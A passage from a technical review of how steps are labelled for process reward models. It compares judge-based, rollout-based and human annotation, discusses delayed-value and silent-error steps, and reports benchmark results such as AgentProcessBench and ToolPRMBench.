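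In 100 spot checks, the automatic labels agreed with human experts 86% of the time. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 92%. The 86% also covers all kinds of steps, so the labels could be less reliable for silent errors, which are the hardest to see.

When DataPRM selected from 16 attempts at each DABStep task, accuracy was 40.89%, compared with 38.00% for majority voting and 29.11% for a mathematics reward model 18 times the size of DataPRM. The next table compares DataPRM with simpler versions for different numbers of attempts.

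| Version | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons without code, two scores | 33.78% | 36.67% | 38.89% |
| Runs code once, two scores | 36.22% | 38.22% | 39.77% |
| Runs code repeatedly, two scores | 36.67% | 38.00% | 39.77% |
| Runs code repeatedly, three scores (DataPRM) | 37.11% | 39.77% | 40.89% |

Running code helped most with four attempts, where it added 2.4 percentage points. Repeated checks were hardly better than a single one. With 16 attempts, the third score added slightly more than running code had. A version that wrote code over several turns but could not run it scored 38.89%, the same as the version without code, so the benefit seems to come from seeing real results. With these checks, DataPRM used about three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a reward model that judges from text alone.

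These comparisons measure how well DataPRM picks among finished attempts, not how many silent errors it catches or how often it wrongly flags a sound step. If DataPRM misses an error early on, it could also keep missing it, because it reads its earlier verdicts when it scores later steps.

Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM's scores as half of the reward when training a 7-billion-parameter model. When DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the actual outcome, they replaced the score with the outcome. The trained model reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis tests, and outperformed a model trained on outcomes alone. But the penalty for any one silent error was small. In a seven-step attempt, changing one score from 1 to 0 lowers the total reward by 0.5 × 1/7, or about 0.07.

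### Can a labeller tell that an error is irrecoverable?

Step 3 of the sales example fits neither of DataPRM's lower scores as Qiu and colleagues define them. It does not qualify for 0.5 because the deletion triggered no feedback, and it does not strictly qualify for 0 because the agent recovered from the deletion.

Part of the problem is that "irrecoverable" can mean either that recovery is impossible or that it is unlikely. A labeller can often check at the time whether recovery is possible. For example, DataPRM could run code to see whether the original sales file still exists. But the labeller has to predict whether the agent will actually recover, which depends on how often that agent checks its work. A score based on this prediction is a kind of value label and depends on the policy in the same way.

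The two meanings differ most for silent errors. A syntax error and the deleted rows are equally easy to fix, but only the syntax error produces a message that alerts the agent. A labeller who asks whether recovery is possible would treat the two mistakes alike, while one who asks whether it is likely would score the deletion much lower.

A later step can also make an earlier error irrecoverable. If the sales agent deleted the rows in memory and later saved the reduced table over the original file, the deletion would be reversible until the save. The save might look routine. The propagation rule would give it −1 for relying on the reduced table, the same label as a harmless set of averages, although the save would do far more damage.

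In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues derive their three scores by rating progress and information gain as 0 or 1 and averaging them, so the labeller doesn't need to make the forecast. The wrong column name in step 1 therefore scores 0.5. The deletion in step 3 makes no progress and reveals nothing, so it scores 0 whether or not the agent later repairs it. A labeller could score the step as soon as it is finished, provided they noticed that the region was gone. But listing the same columns a second time would also score 0, for the same reasons, even though it does no harm.

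## Labels computed from sampled continuations

Rollout labels, which are computed from sampled continuations, don't require a person or a model to judge the step. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced this method for mathematics and defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

### How the method works

Labelling one step takes four operations:

1. Freeze the prefix, including the step itself.
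2. Have a model, called the completer, sample K continuations from there to the end of the task.
3. Compare each final answer with the known correct one.
4. Turn the results into a label.

A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. In step 3 of the sales example, the agent deletes a region. Suppose the completer continues from that step eight times, and three continuations succeed because it detects the missing region. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step.

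The soft label estimates the step's value under the completer, while the hard label records only whether any of the completer's K continuations succeeded. If each continuation succeeds with probability q, all K fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the step gets a positive hard label with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K.

| True chance of success, q | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% |
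| 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 83% | 97% |

With eight continuations, a step that leaves a one-in-five chance of success usually gets the same hard label as a perfect step. Extra continuations make soft labels more accurate but hard labels more lenient. *Math-Shepherd* reports that hard labels for 160 hand-checked steps were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more than four, because more wrong steps got positive labels.

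Soft labels are noisy when K is small. At q = 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error is about 0.18. That may be good enough for a rough estimate of value, but progress is the difference between two such estimates, which is noisier. If a search raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimated chance will fall about one time in four with eight continuations from each point. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

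### Why the method seems made for delayed value

Rollout labels measure what a step leads to, which a labeller can't see from the step alone. The wrong column name in step 1 looks like a failure, but it gets a high soft label if most continuations then list the columns and finish the task. Nobody has to spot the deletion in step 3, because continuations that overlook it end one region short and count as failures. Sampling also reduces the role of luck, because the label draws on several continuations, whereas an annotator reading a finished attempt sees only one.

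The same reliance on later steps causes errors if the label is supposed to show whether a step is correct. A wrong step becomes a false positive when the completer repairs it, and a correct step becomes a false negative when the completer fails after it.

Xie and colleagues give an example of each, using a reward model trained on hard rollout labels. In one solution, the solver has to factorise 10,101 and wrongly claims that 481 is prime (it equals 13 × 37). The reward model scored this step 88.9 out of 100. In another, the solver correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the reward model scored the step only 40.3.

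Rollout labels can also place an error at the wrong step. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four completers to label the solutions in ProcessBench, sampling eight continuations per step. The first step with no successful continuation was treated as the predicted error. On questions that a completer usually solved, the prediction was often close to the real mistake but tended to come after it. The completer could still recover right after the mistake, but not once more errors had built up. In the sales example, the hard label could stay positive at step 3 and turn negative only when the agent reports the incomplete averages.

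Predictions that came too early were concentrated on questions that the completer rarely solved. A stronger completer should therefore produce fewer false negatives, but it can also produce more false positives because it is better at correcting mistakes.

### Rollouts compared with judges and people

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained reward models on three sets of labels. Two sets covered the same 860,000 mathematics solutions, labelled once by rollouts and once by a large language model. The third was PRM800K, with about 264,000 human-labelled samples. The table shows how well each reward model found the first error in ProcessBench solutions, and how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

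| Source of labels | Finding the first error (average F1) | Choosing among eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on rollout labels was the worst overall at finding errors, but not on every kind of problem. On school-level problems, its F1 score was 74.0, against 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3, and it recognised only 54% of the correct solutions as free of error, compared with 86% for the human-label model. False negatives in the rollout labels would produce this pattern, since a completer often fails on hard problems even after a sound step.

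The Qwen team also tested reward models on solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. A model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data located the flaw in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

The team kept a solution only when rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this smaller set was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team later filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million in the same way, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 73.5.

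This consensus filter probably removes many delayed-value steps. If a judge spots the deletion in the sales example but the completer often repairs it, the two methods give different labels and the filter discards the whole attempt. The remaining labels are cleaner partly because the filter has removed the hardest cases.

### Correcting noisy labels

Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead of discarding them. They counted a successful continuation as a failure for a step if their language-model judge found that it explicitly revised or rejected that step. In the sales example, all three successes after the deletion depended on restoring the rows, so the soft label would fall from 0.375 to 0 and the hard label from 1 to 0. Across seven completers, hard labels matched human labels on 61% to 67% of steps before this correction and on 67% to 71% after it.

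The correction removes only false positives. When a continuation fails, the failure doesn't show whether the error was in the labelled step or a later one. Xie and colleagues therefore added a second stage, noise-aware training, in which they trained a reward model on the corrected labels and used it to rescore every step. Where the score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained the model again. They repeated this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1.

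On ProcessBench, the average F1 score was 30.4 with the original rollout labels, 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after noise-aware training. The second stage assumes that a label is usually wrong when the reward model's prediction differs strongly from it, which is risky for delayed-value steps. Continuations may show that an odd-looking probe helps, while a reward model given only the prefix scores it low. Retraining would then replace the better label with the worse one.

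SCAN adjusts the labels for the completer's ability without using a judge. It divides a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If the completer solves a question 40% of the time and 30% of continuations from a step succeed, the label becomes 0.75 instead of 0.3. SCAN uses these adjusted labels starting two steps before the predicted error, because the real mistake often lies just before the predicted one. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels.

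SCAN also saves computation. Sampling eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 runs. When a solution has the right answer and the completer usually solves the question, Ding and colleagues skip this sampling and label every step as correct. Together with a small completer of 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the computation needed for labelling to 6% of the standard method's. The shortcut introduced little noise in mathematics, but it would label the deletion in the successful sales attempt as correct without sampling any continuations.

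A reward model trained on 101,000 of these samples scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on PRM800K. With 197,000 samples and two additional completers, the score rose to 59.1. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points, measured from the 19.9 scored by a general mathematics model prompted to find errors. A reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data, which scored 28.9, is a fairer baseline.

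Another approach is to choose better training examples. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images. The dataset has 3.17 million steps, each labelled with 16 continuations, but hard labels marked only 3.6% of the steps as wrong. Li and colleagues argue that positive steps with very few successes are often mistakes that the completer happened to correct. They rank each solution by

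(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

where p is the share of steps with a positive hard label and R is the average soft label of those steps. The formula favours solutions that mix good and bad steps and whose good steps usually lead to success. Suppose 70% of a solution's steps are positive. It scores 0.21 if those steps have an average soft label of 0.8, but only 0.05 if the average is 0.2. A solution with no negative steps also scores about 0.05, however reliable its labels are.

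Training on the top 10% of solutions gave one base model an F1 score of 65.5 on human-labelled steps, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset. A second base model needed the top 25% to match its full-data result.

Hard labels are lenient, but Li and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowered the score. With the first base model, it fell from 65.1 to 64.3 and then 63.0 as they raised the threshold, and soft labels did worse still, at 61.5. The Qwen team also got its best results by counting a single success as enough. A stricter rule removes some lucky recoveries, but it also rejects correct steps on hard problems, which seems to do more damage.

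### Are human labels the right yardstick?

Most of these tests compare rollout labels with human judgements of correctness. A supporter of value labels could object that this is the wrong standard, because an accurate value estimate can be high even after a wrong step. The Qwen team similarly distinguishes process reward models, which it thinks should judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success.

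The team's selection results give the objection some support, and the test may even have underrated rollout labels. The test multiplied the scores of all the steps, but each step's value estimate already covers the rest of the attempt, so successive estimates overlap. For models trained on rollouts, the team found that using only the last step's score worked significantly better.

However, the objection is a stronger argument for soft labels than for hard ones. With eight continuations, hard labels barely distinguish a 20% chance of success from a 90% chance, so they are poor estimates of value as well as of correctness. The selection results are also weak evidence, because the three reward models scored within one percentage point of each other and all did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A value measured with the completer also may not hold for the agent in training.

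A developer who wants both kinds of information can train a model to predict them separately. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes one such reward model, DuaShepherd, which has two separate outputs and beat a value-only model.

### Rollout labels for agents

Choosing a measure for scoring steps is harder with agents, because many of their actions are neither correct nor incorrect. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) applied rollouts to agents in simulated shopping, database and household tasks. Its method, IPR, follows an expert's trajectory and lets the agent propose its own action at each step. A fixed copy of the agent then finishes the task five times from each action, and the average final reward becomes the action's score. If the agent's action scores clearly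 lower than the expert's and its attempt also ends with a lower reward, the pair becomes a training example.

On the shopping task, Xiong and colleagues checked the scores against a separate formula that rates how close each web page is to the goal. The scores and the formula ranked the same action higher in up to 82% of pairs. IPR averaged a reward of 69.4 across the tasks, against 66.4 for a method that compares only whole attempts, but its training took three times as long.

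The expert trajectories had at most 20 turns, and the environments were simulated. Outside such settings, even freezing the prefix is difficult. In mathematics this only requires copying text, but for an agent, every continuation must also start with the same files, database entries and web pages. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system that saves the state of the environment and the agent's history before each action, to help agents recover from mistakes. Restoring a saved state can recover a deleted file but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

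Restoring only the conversation can corrupt the labels. Suppose the first continuation after step 3 of the sales example puts the missing rows back into a shared file. The second continuation then starts from the repaired file and may succeed without detecting the mistake. With a full reset, continuations can reveal damage that is hard to see in the step itself. If step 3 had overwritten the only copy of the data, every continuation would fail, and the label would be 0.

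The environment may also respond differently each time, as Choudhury points out in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025). If a program starts every continuation after the search results arrive, the label reflects those particular results. To measure how well the search works on average, the program has to reset to the moment before the search and run it again for each continuation.

The computation needed for labelling rises steeply with the length of the task. If an attempt has T steps and each continuation runs to the same total length, labelling every step with K continuations takes K × T(T − 1)/2 further steps. With K = 8, that is 360 steps for a ten-step solution but more than 16,000 for a 64-turn software repair, where many steps involve running tools. Long tasks also tend to have low success rates. If an agent has a 2% chance of success after a sound step, all eight continuations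 fail 85% of the time, and the step is labelled 0.

Sampling is more practical when the environment is fast. *ProAct* (2026) uses sampled continuations to estimate value in lightweight environments where agents can quickly collect millions of steps. *AgentRM* (2025) organises attempts into a search tree to avoid repeating exploration, and averages the results of complete continuations from each new branch.

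Choudhury computes labels from many complete attempts, without restarting the agent partway through a task. The program groups attempts that contain the same action after the same history, and the average outcome of each group becomes that action's label. With 10,000 attempts per round on ALFWorld, a household text game, three rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. The method works less well once attempts diverge, because a late step may occur in only one of them. Its label is then the outcome of that attempt, so the deletion and the repair in the successful sales attempt could both receive the highest label.

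Xi and colleagues replace repeated continuations with temporal-difference estimates, which use the reward model's predictions along a single attempt. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.4 before a probe, 0.5 after it and 0.7 after the next step, and the step after that completes the task. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probe's label is the starting prediction plus these changes, with each later change multiplied by a further factor of λ. With λ = 0.5, the label is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, so the probe gets some credit for what followed.

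Computing labels from a single attempt and its predicted values takes much less compute than sampling continuations, but the credit for a later gain is multiplied by λ for each step of delay. At λ = 0.5, a gain ten steps later adds only about a thousandth of its size to the label, compared with 60% at λ = 0.95. Further rounds of training can carry the credit back to earlier actions as the predictions improve. A higher λ carries it back at once, but makes each label depend more on how that one attempt happened to end.

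## How often delayed-value steps are misclassified

Every labelling method can mislabel a step whose effect comes late, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The best available figures come from benchmarks that compare models' step labels with those of human experts. AgentProcessBench, released in March 2026, is the most relevant for agents because it includes a neutral label.

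### How the experts labelled AgentProcessBench

Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four existing test sets. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research questions that may require web searches and files. BFCL tests whether an agent calls functions correctly, and τ²-Bench simulates conversations with customers. Five models attempted every task, which produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps to label.

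Two experts independently labelled every step +1, 0 or −1, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, which is common when one label is much more frequent than the others:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two published figures imply that the experts would agree about 53% of the time by chance. The experts therefore achieved about 77% of the agreement possible beyond chance, which most researchers would call substantial.

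These figures provide little information about the ambiguous steps. The benchmark has only about 450 neutral steps, and the experts disagreed on about 930 steps overall, so they could have disagreed on every neutral step and still reached 89.1% agreement. Fan and colleagues do not report agreement for each label, so readers cannot tell from the paper how reliable the neutral labels are.

The experts also saw labels suggested by three language models, which could have raised agreement without improving accuracy. Fan and colleagues reply that the final labels matched each model's suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. The experts therefore often overruled the models, but they may have relied on the suggestions more when a step was hard to judge.

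### Results for 20 judging models

Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same trajectories. The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of trajectories in which the model and the experts put the first −1 on the same step or both found no error.

| Judging model | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
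| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The best model mislabelled nearly one step in five and got the first error wrong in a third of trajectories. Stronger models have appeared since, so current judges can probably do better.

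Step accuracy can overstate how well a judge detects errors, because most steps are good. By a rough calculation from the published shares, a judge that labelled every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time, and eight of the 20 models did worse. On BFCL, such a judge would score about 77%, roughly level with the third-best model. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview without thinking labelled 77.6% of BFCL steps correctly but located the first error in only 40.8% of trajectories.

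The error-propagation rule also makes the labels depend on one another. If an agent builds ten steps on one mistake, a judge can get all eleven labels right or wrong depending on whether it detects that mistake. The 8,509 steps therefore contain far fewer than 8,509 independent decisions.

### Why neutral steps are the hardest

Fan and colleagues published confusion matrices, which show how often a model chose each label for each correct label, for two of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Both models gave +1 too often, Qwen more so than Gemini. Both were least accurate on neutral steps. They gave these steps a mix of all three labels, and their wrong labels were most often positive.

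This resembles the result for AEWM, whose lowest score was on exploratory actions. Qiu and colleagues found the opposite bias, with reward models penalising recoverable failures too heavily. Judges could have both biases if they rely on how a step looks, because a fruitless search runs without errors while a failed command ends in an error message.

Fan and colleagues attribute misclassification to the ambiguity of neutral steps, whose usefulness often shows only later. They argue that this "weak and delayed supervisory signal" makes the steps hard to judge "from the local step alone".

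The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay. Each judge received the complete trajectory, including later steps, although the prompt told it to avoid hindsight. Other causes could produce the same pattern. Neutral steps are rare, so +1 is a good guess for an unsure judge. The written definition of 0 covers restatements, outside failures and ambiguous results, which have little in common. The experts' labels may also be least reliable for these steps.

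The existing data are enough to test whether delay is the main cause of misclassification. Some neutral steps, such as restating the question or opening a web page that fails to load, have no delayed effect. If judges label these steps positive as often as they do searches whose value depends on later steps, delay is probably not the main cause.

A second test would show a judge the trajectory up to the step in question, then reveal the later steps one at a time and allow the judge to use hindsight. If delay causes the errors, accuracy should improve when the step's effect becomes visible.

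### How quitting early flatters a weak agent

The propagation rule penalises every step built on a mistake, which raises the share of correct steps for agents that give up early. Fan and colleagues call this behaviour "fail-fast". One such agent is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the least successful of the five.

An agent that makes its first mistake in step 4 and stops there gets 75% of its steps right. One that builds on the same mistake for eight more steps gets only 25% right, even though it did just as well before the mistake and had a chance to recover. Failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones, averaging 7.8 steps on GAIA compared with 4.0.

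Fan and colleagues recommend also looking at the first error, because its position does not depend on how long the agent continues afterwards.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Imperfect step labels can still be useful. In a best-of-8 test on GAIA, Fan and colleagues used five models as selectors and compared several ways of choosing an attempt:

- **Outcome only:** take the first attempt that the selector judges successful.
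- **Share of positive steps:** take the attempt with the highest proportion of +1 labels.
- **Two-stage:** keep the attempts judged successful, then use the step labels to choose among them.

| Selector | Outcome only | Share of positive steps | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
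| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the outcome judgement helped all five selectors. Even with both kinds of information, only three of the five beat majority voting, which uses no judge and scored 49.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. All the scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test used 53 tasks. If so, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking and Gemini each improved by one task, and the Qwen thinking model, which gained the most, improved by eight. The outcome-only method is a weak baseline because it takes the first approved attempt without comparing it with the others. A majority vote among the approved attempts would be a fairer baseline.

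Fan and colleagues also tried using the number of positive steps instead of their share. The count did worse with every selector, by 3.8 to 7.6 points, because it favours long attempts, and long attempts on GAIA fail more often. Using the share favours agents that quit early, but that bias did less harm here.

### What other agent benchmarks leave out

Three other benchmarks test judges of agents, and each avoids the neutral step in its own way.

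The Youtu-Agent Team's *CUARewardBench* (2025) covers agents that operate desktop software. It defines an action as good if it raises the chance of success, bad if it lowers that chance, and redundant if it changes nothing. The annotators largely excluded redundant actions, which the team found less harmful than bad ones and considerably harder to identify reliably. They also labelled only key actions: 182 good ones that were not obvious choices, and 164 bad ones that looked reasonable. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about useless exploration, but its bad actions closely resemble silent errors.

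Two of the team's prompts come close to a test of how delay affects labelling. One showed the judge the attempt only up to the action being judged, and the other showed the whole attempt. The table gives the share of bad actions each judge caught and its overall accuracy on good and bad actions.

| Judging model | Bad actions caught, steps so far | Bad actions caught, whole attempt | Accuracy, steps so far | Accuracy, whole attempt |
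|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 50.0% | 43.3% | 52.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 41.5% | 59.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 34.8% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 44.5% | 67.7% | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 59.1% | 26.2% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 50.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 59.5% |

The team argues that a judge without the later steps is easily fooled by actions that look reasonable in isolation. Two models fit that account, but the other four caught fewer bad actions when they saw all the steps. Even GLM-4.5V-106B, which caught many more, did so by becoming stricter. The share of good actions it recognised fell from 89.0% to 66.1%, and its overall accuracy barely changed. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the later steps, but it does show that a judge given those steps won't necessarily use them well.

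*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) omits both the neutral label and the later steps. In each of its 984 test cases, the judge sees the history of an attempt and has to choose between a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Claude-4.5-haiku averaged 75.1% and GPT-5 averaged 74.4%, while the best of three small models trained for the purpose reached 78.6%.

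Li and colleagues' filtering removes pairs whose difference would emerge only from later events. They used three language models to judge whether the correct action was strictly better given the history alone. They kept a pair if all three judgments were yes, discarded it if all three were no, and had people check some of the cases in between. A careful reader can spot most of the remaining mistakes immediately. In one example, the agent passes file paths to a copy command that accepts only files in the current folder.

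The third benchmark has no step labels. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models whether 1,019 attempts at computer tasks had succeeded. The best judge was right 89.7% of the time on the full set and 69.7% on a set of hard cases, where a judge that always answered "failed" would do equally well. In about two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task, which suggests that the leniency in AgentProcessBench is not specific to step labels.

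This benchmark's closest equivalent to a neutral label is a three-level rating of how well a successful attempt avoided wasted steps. The best of the strong judges that Sun and colleagues compared scored 71.4% on this rating, averaged equally over the three levels. So judges also do worse at recognising wasted effort than success when they rate a whole attempt.

### Does error grow with delay?

No published study appears to measure how labelling error varies with the delay between a step and its effect. Several measure something closely related, usually while asking a model to find the mistake that caused a failure.

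*TrajAudit* (2026) tests a method for diagnosing coding agents. The method found 19% to 26% of decisive errors when they fell in the first fifth of an attempt, and 54% to 57% when they fell near the middle. When it missed an error, it often chose a later step, where the effects had become visible. This is consistent with delayed effects causing the misses, but an early mistake can also have an immediate effect, so an error's position alone doesn't show whether its effect was delayed.

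Distance from the end of the attempt is another substitute. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people mark the root cause of 1,140 failures. The root cause came a median of 48 steps before the end. The strongest of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of cases. However, the harm may first show before the last step, or may not show at all. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use attempts ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct.

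Rahman and colleagues also tested how well six judges could find the first mistake in a failed attempt. The best judge found it in 26.8% of software attempts, 32.3% of computer-use attempts and 63.2% of scientific attempts, which were much shorter. Longer attempts allow more delay between a step and its effect, but they also give the judge more steps to choose from, and the three kinds of task differ in other ways.

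Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, come closest to measuring this, because they measured when each attempt became unlikely to succeed. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed attempts and counted how often it succeeded, using an average of 331 continuations per attempt. The decisive step was the one with the largest drop in the chance of success. A median of six steps later, the attempt reached a point of no return, after which success was very unlikely.

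Four judges, including two from the GPT-6 family, then tried to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps they named, the chance of success had not dropped. They placed 67 labels too early and 88 too late. The judges rarely chose the step where the first failing test or error message appeared, so they were not simply waiting for visible trouble.

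Some of these mismatches are not misclassifications. The judges looked for mistakes, whereas Shen and colleagues measured value, and a real mistake may not lower the value if the agent usually repairs it. The measurement is also noisy. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so no single step clearly caused the failure.

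The rubric may have widened the gap. The judges used Rahman and colleagues' definition of a mistake as a decision the agent commits to, rather than a passive look at the environment. But 81% of the decisive steps were reads, such as opening a file, often as the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. A judge following the rubric would mark such a step only if the wrong idea was already clear in the agent's reasoning. Edits made up 6% of decisive steps but 31% of the judges' labels.

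Shen and colleagues could use the same data to test directly whether judges do worse when the first visible symptom appears longer after the decisive step. For most of the 47 failures, they know both, along with each judge's answer. With so few failures and so much uncertainty about which steps were decisive, the test would detect only a strong effect.

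## Annotation procedures that reduce ambiguity

Benchmarks that test judging models against human labels are only as reliable as the procedure that produced those labels. Annotators sometimes disagree because the step itself is ambiguous, but also because of what they can see, how they were trained, how much of an attempt they judge at once, and how disputed labels are handled.

### What annotators see

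Lightman and colleagues gave PRM800K's labellers the correct final answer to each problem but withheld the worked solution. The answer helped labellers notice when they had misunderstood a problem, while a worked solution might have biased them towards one path. This procedure suits steps with delayed value fairly well, because labellers don't compare an unusual opening with an official solution.

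Knowing the answer could still bias the labels on doubtful steps. In the second phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers chose wrong solutions that their reward model rated highly. A labeller who sees a wrong answer knows there is a mistake somewhere and may blame the first step that looks odd. Lightman and colleagues did not compare these labels with labels from people who weren't given the answer.

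AgentProcessBench gave its annotators several aids, including official solutions and labels from three models. Fan and colleagues added these aids because the many ambiguous steps in complex tasks, such as web research and customer service, had made annotators less consistent in pilot studies. They interpreted the 66.9% to 72.1% agreement between the final labels and the models' labels as a sign of independent judgement.

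These percentages can't show that the experts' labels were independent of the model's suggestions. Suppose experts working without suggestions would agree with the model on 60% of steps. If they see its labels and adopt them on a quarter of the remaining steps, agreement rises to 70%. But experts who ignored the suggestions could also agree with the model on 70% of steps. To tell these cases apart, a second group of experts would have to label the same steps without the suggestions.

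*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring, the pull of an earlier value on a later judgement, in models acting as judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a note that the text was a revision and giving its previous score. That score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note, by an average of 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect was weakest on code reviews.

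A second experiment is closer to step labelling because it used categories. People had sorted 441 samples into three classes. The samples came from a system that checks messaging campaigns, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. On the other 219 samples, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

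Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label prevented the average loss of accuracy on those 219 samples. But a similar warning did not reduce the effect when the researchers tried it on one of the numerically scored texts. So Fan and colleagues' instruction to verify each step may have helped, but we can't assume it did.

The experiments tested models, not people, and used earlier judgements that were random or wrong. The suggestions in AgentProcessBench were often right, so they may have improved many of the step labels. The risk is greatest on neutral steps, which models tend to mark as positive.

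Annotators can avoid much of the risk of being swayed by existing labels if they make their own judgments first. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, a reviewer judges each attempt before seeing the first annotator's work. The annotators of *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents act with awareness of risk, never saw the judging models' labels. The procedure in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, carries more risk because Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before two people checked and finalised them. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, may partly reflect the shared draft. However, the draft also made it feasible to label more than 63,000 steps.

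Silent errors require a different procedure, because reading the record more carefully may not reveal them. Under the guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators get the reference solution and access to the environment in which the coding agent worked. If an attempt failed, they start from the failing test, find the step that produced the error, and trace it back through the earlier decisions that led to it. If the sales agent had reported its incomplete table, annotators using this method would trace the missing region back to the deletion in step 3. However, the method finds only mistakes that a test exposes, and working backwards from a known failure invites hindsight bias.

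### Choosing and checking annotators

Screening reduces disagreement caused by labellers applying the same rules differently. Before PRM800K's second phase, every labeller was tested on 30 problems in which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 new test problems into each of ten rounds of work. They removed labellers whose quality fell too far and wrote training material about common mistakes.

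A 30-problem test separates labellers only roughly. If each problem is scored pass or fail, the pass mark is 23. A labeller whose long-run agreement is 70% would pass about 28% of the time, and one at 80% would fail about 24% of the time. Repeated checks correct some of these errors.

The test problems checked whether labellers could find mistakes, so someone could pass with an unusual idea of what separates a positive step from a neutral one. Such tests also favour labellers who agree with the researchers' conventions, which makes labels more consistent, but the conventions could still be wrong.

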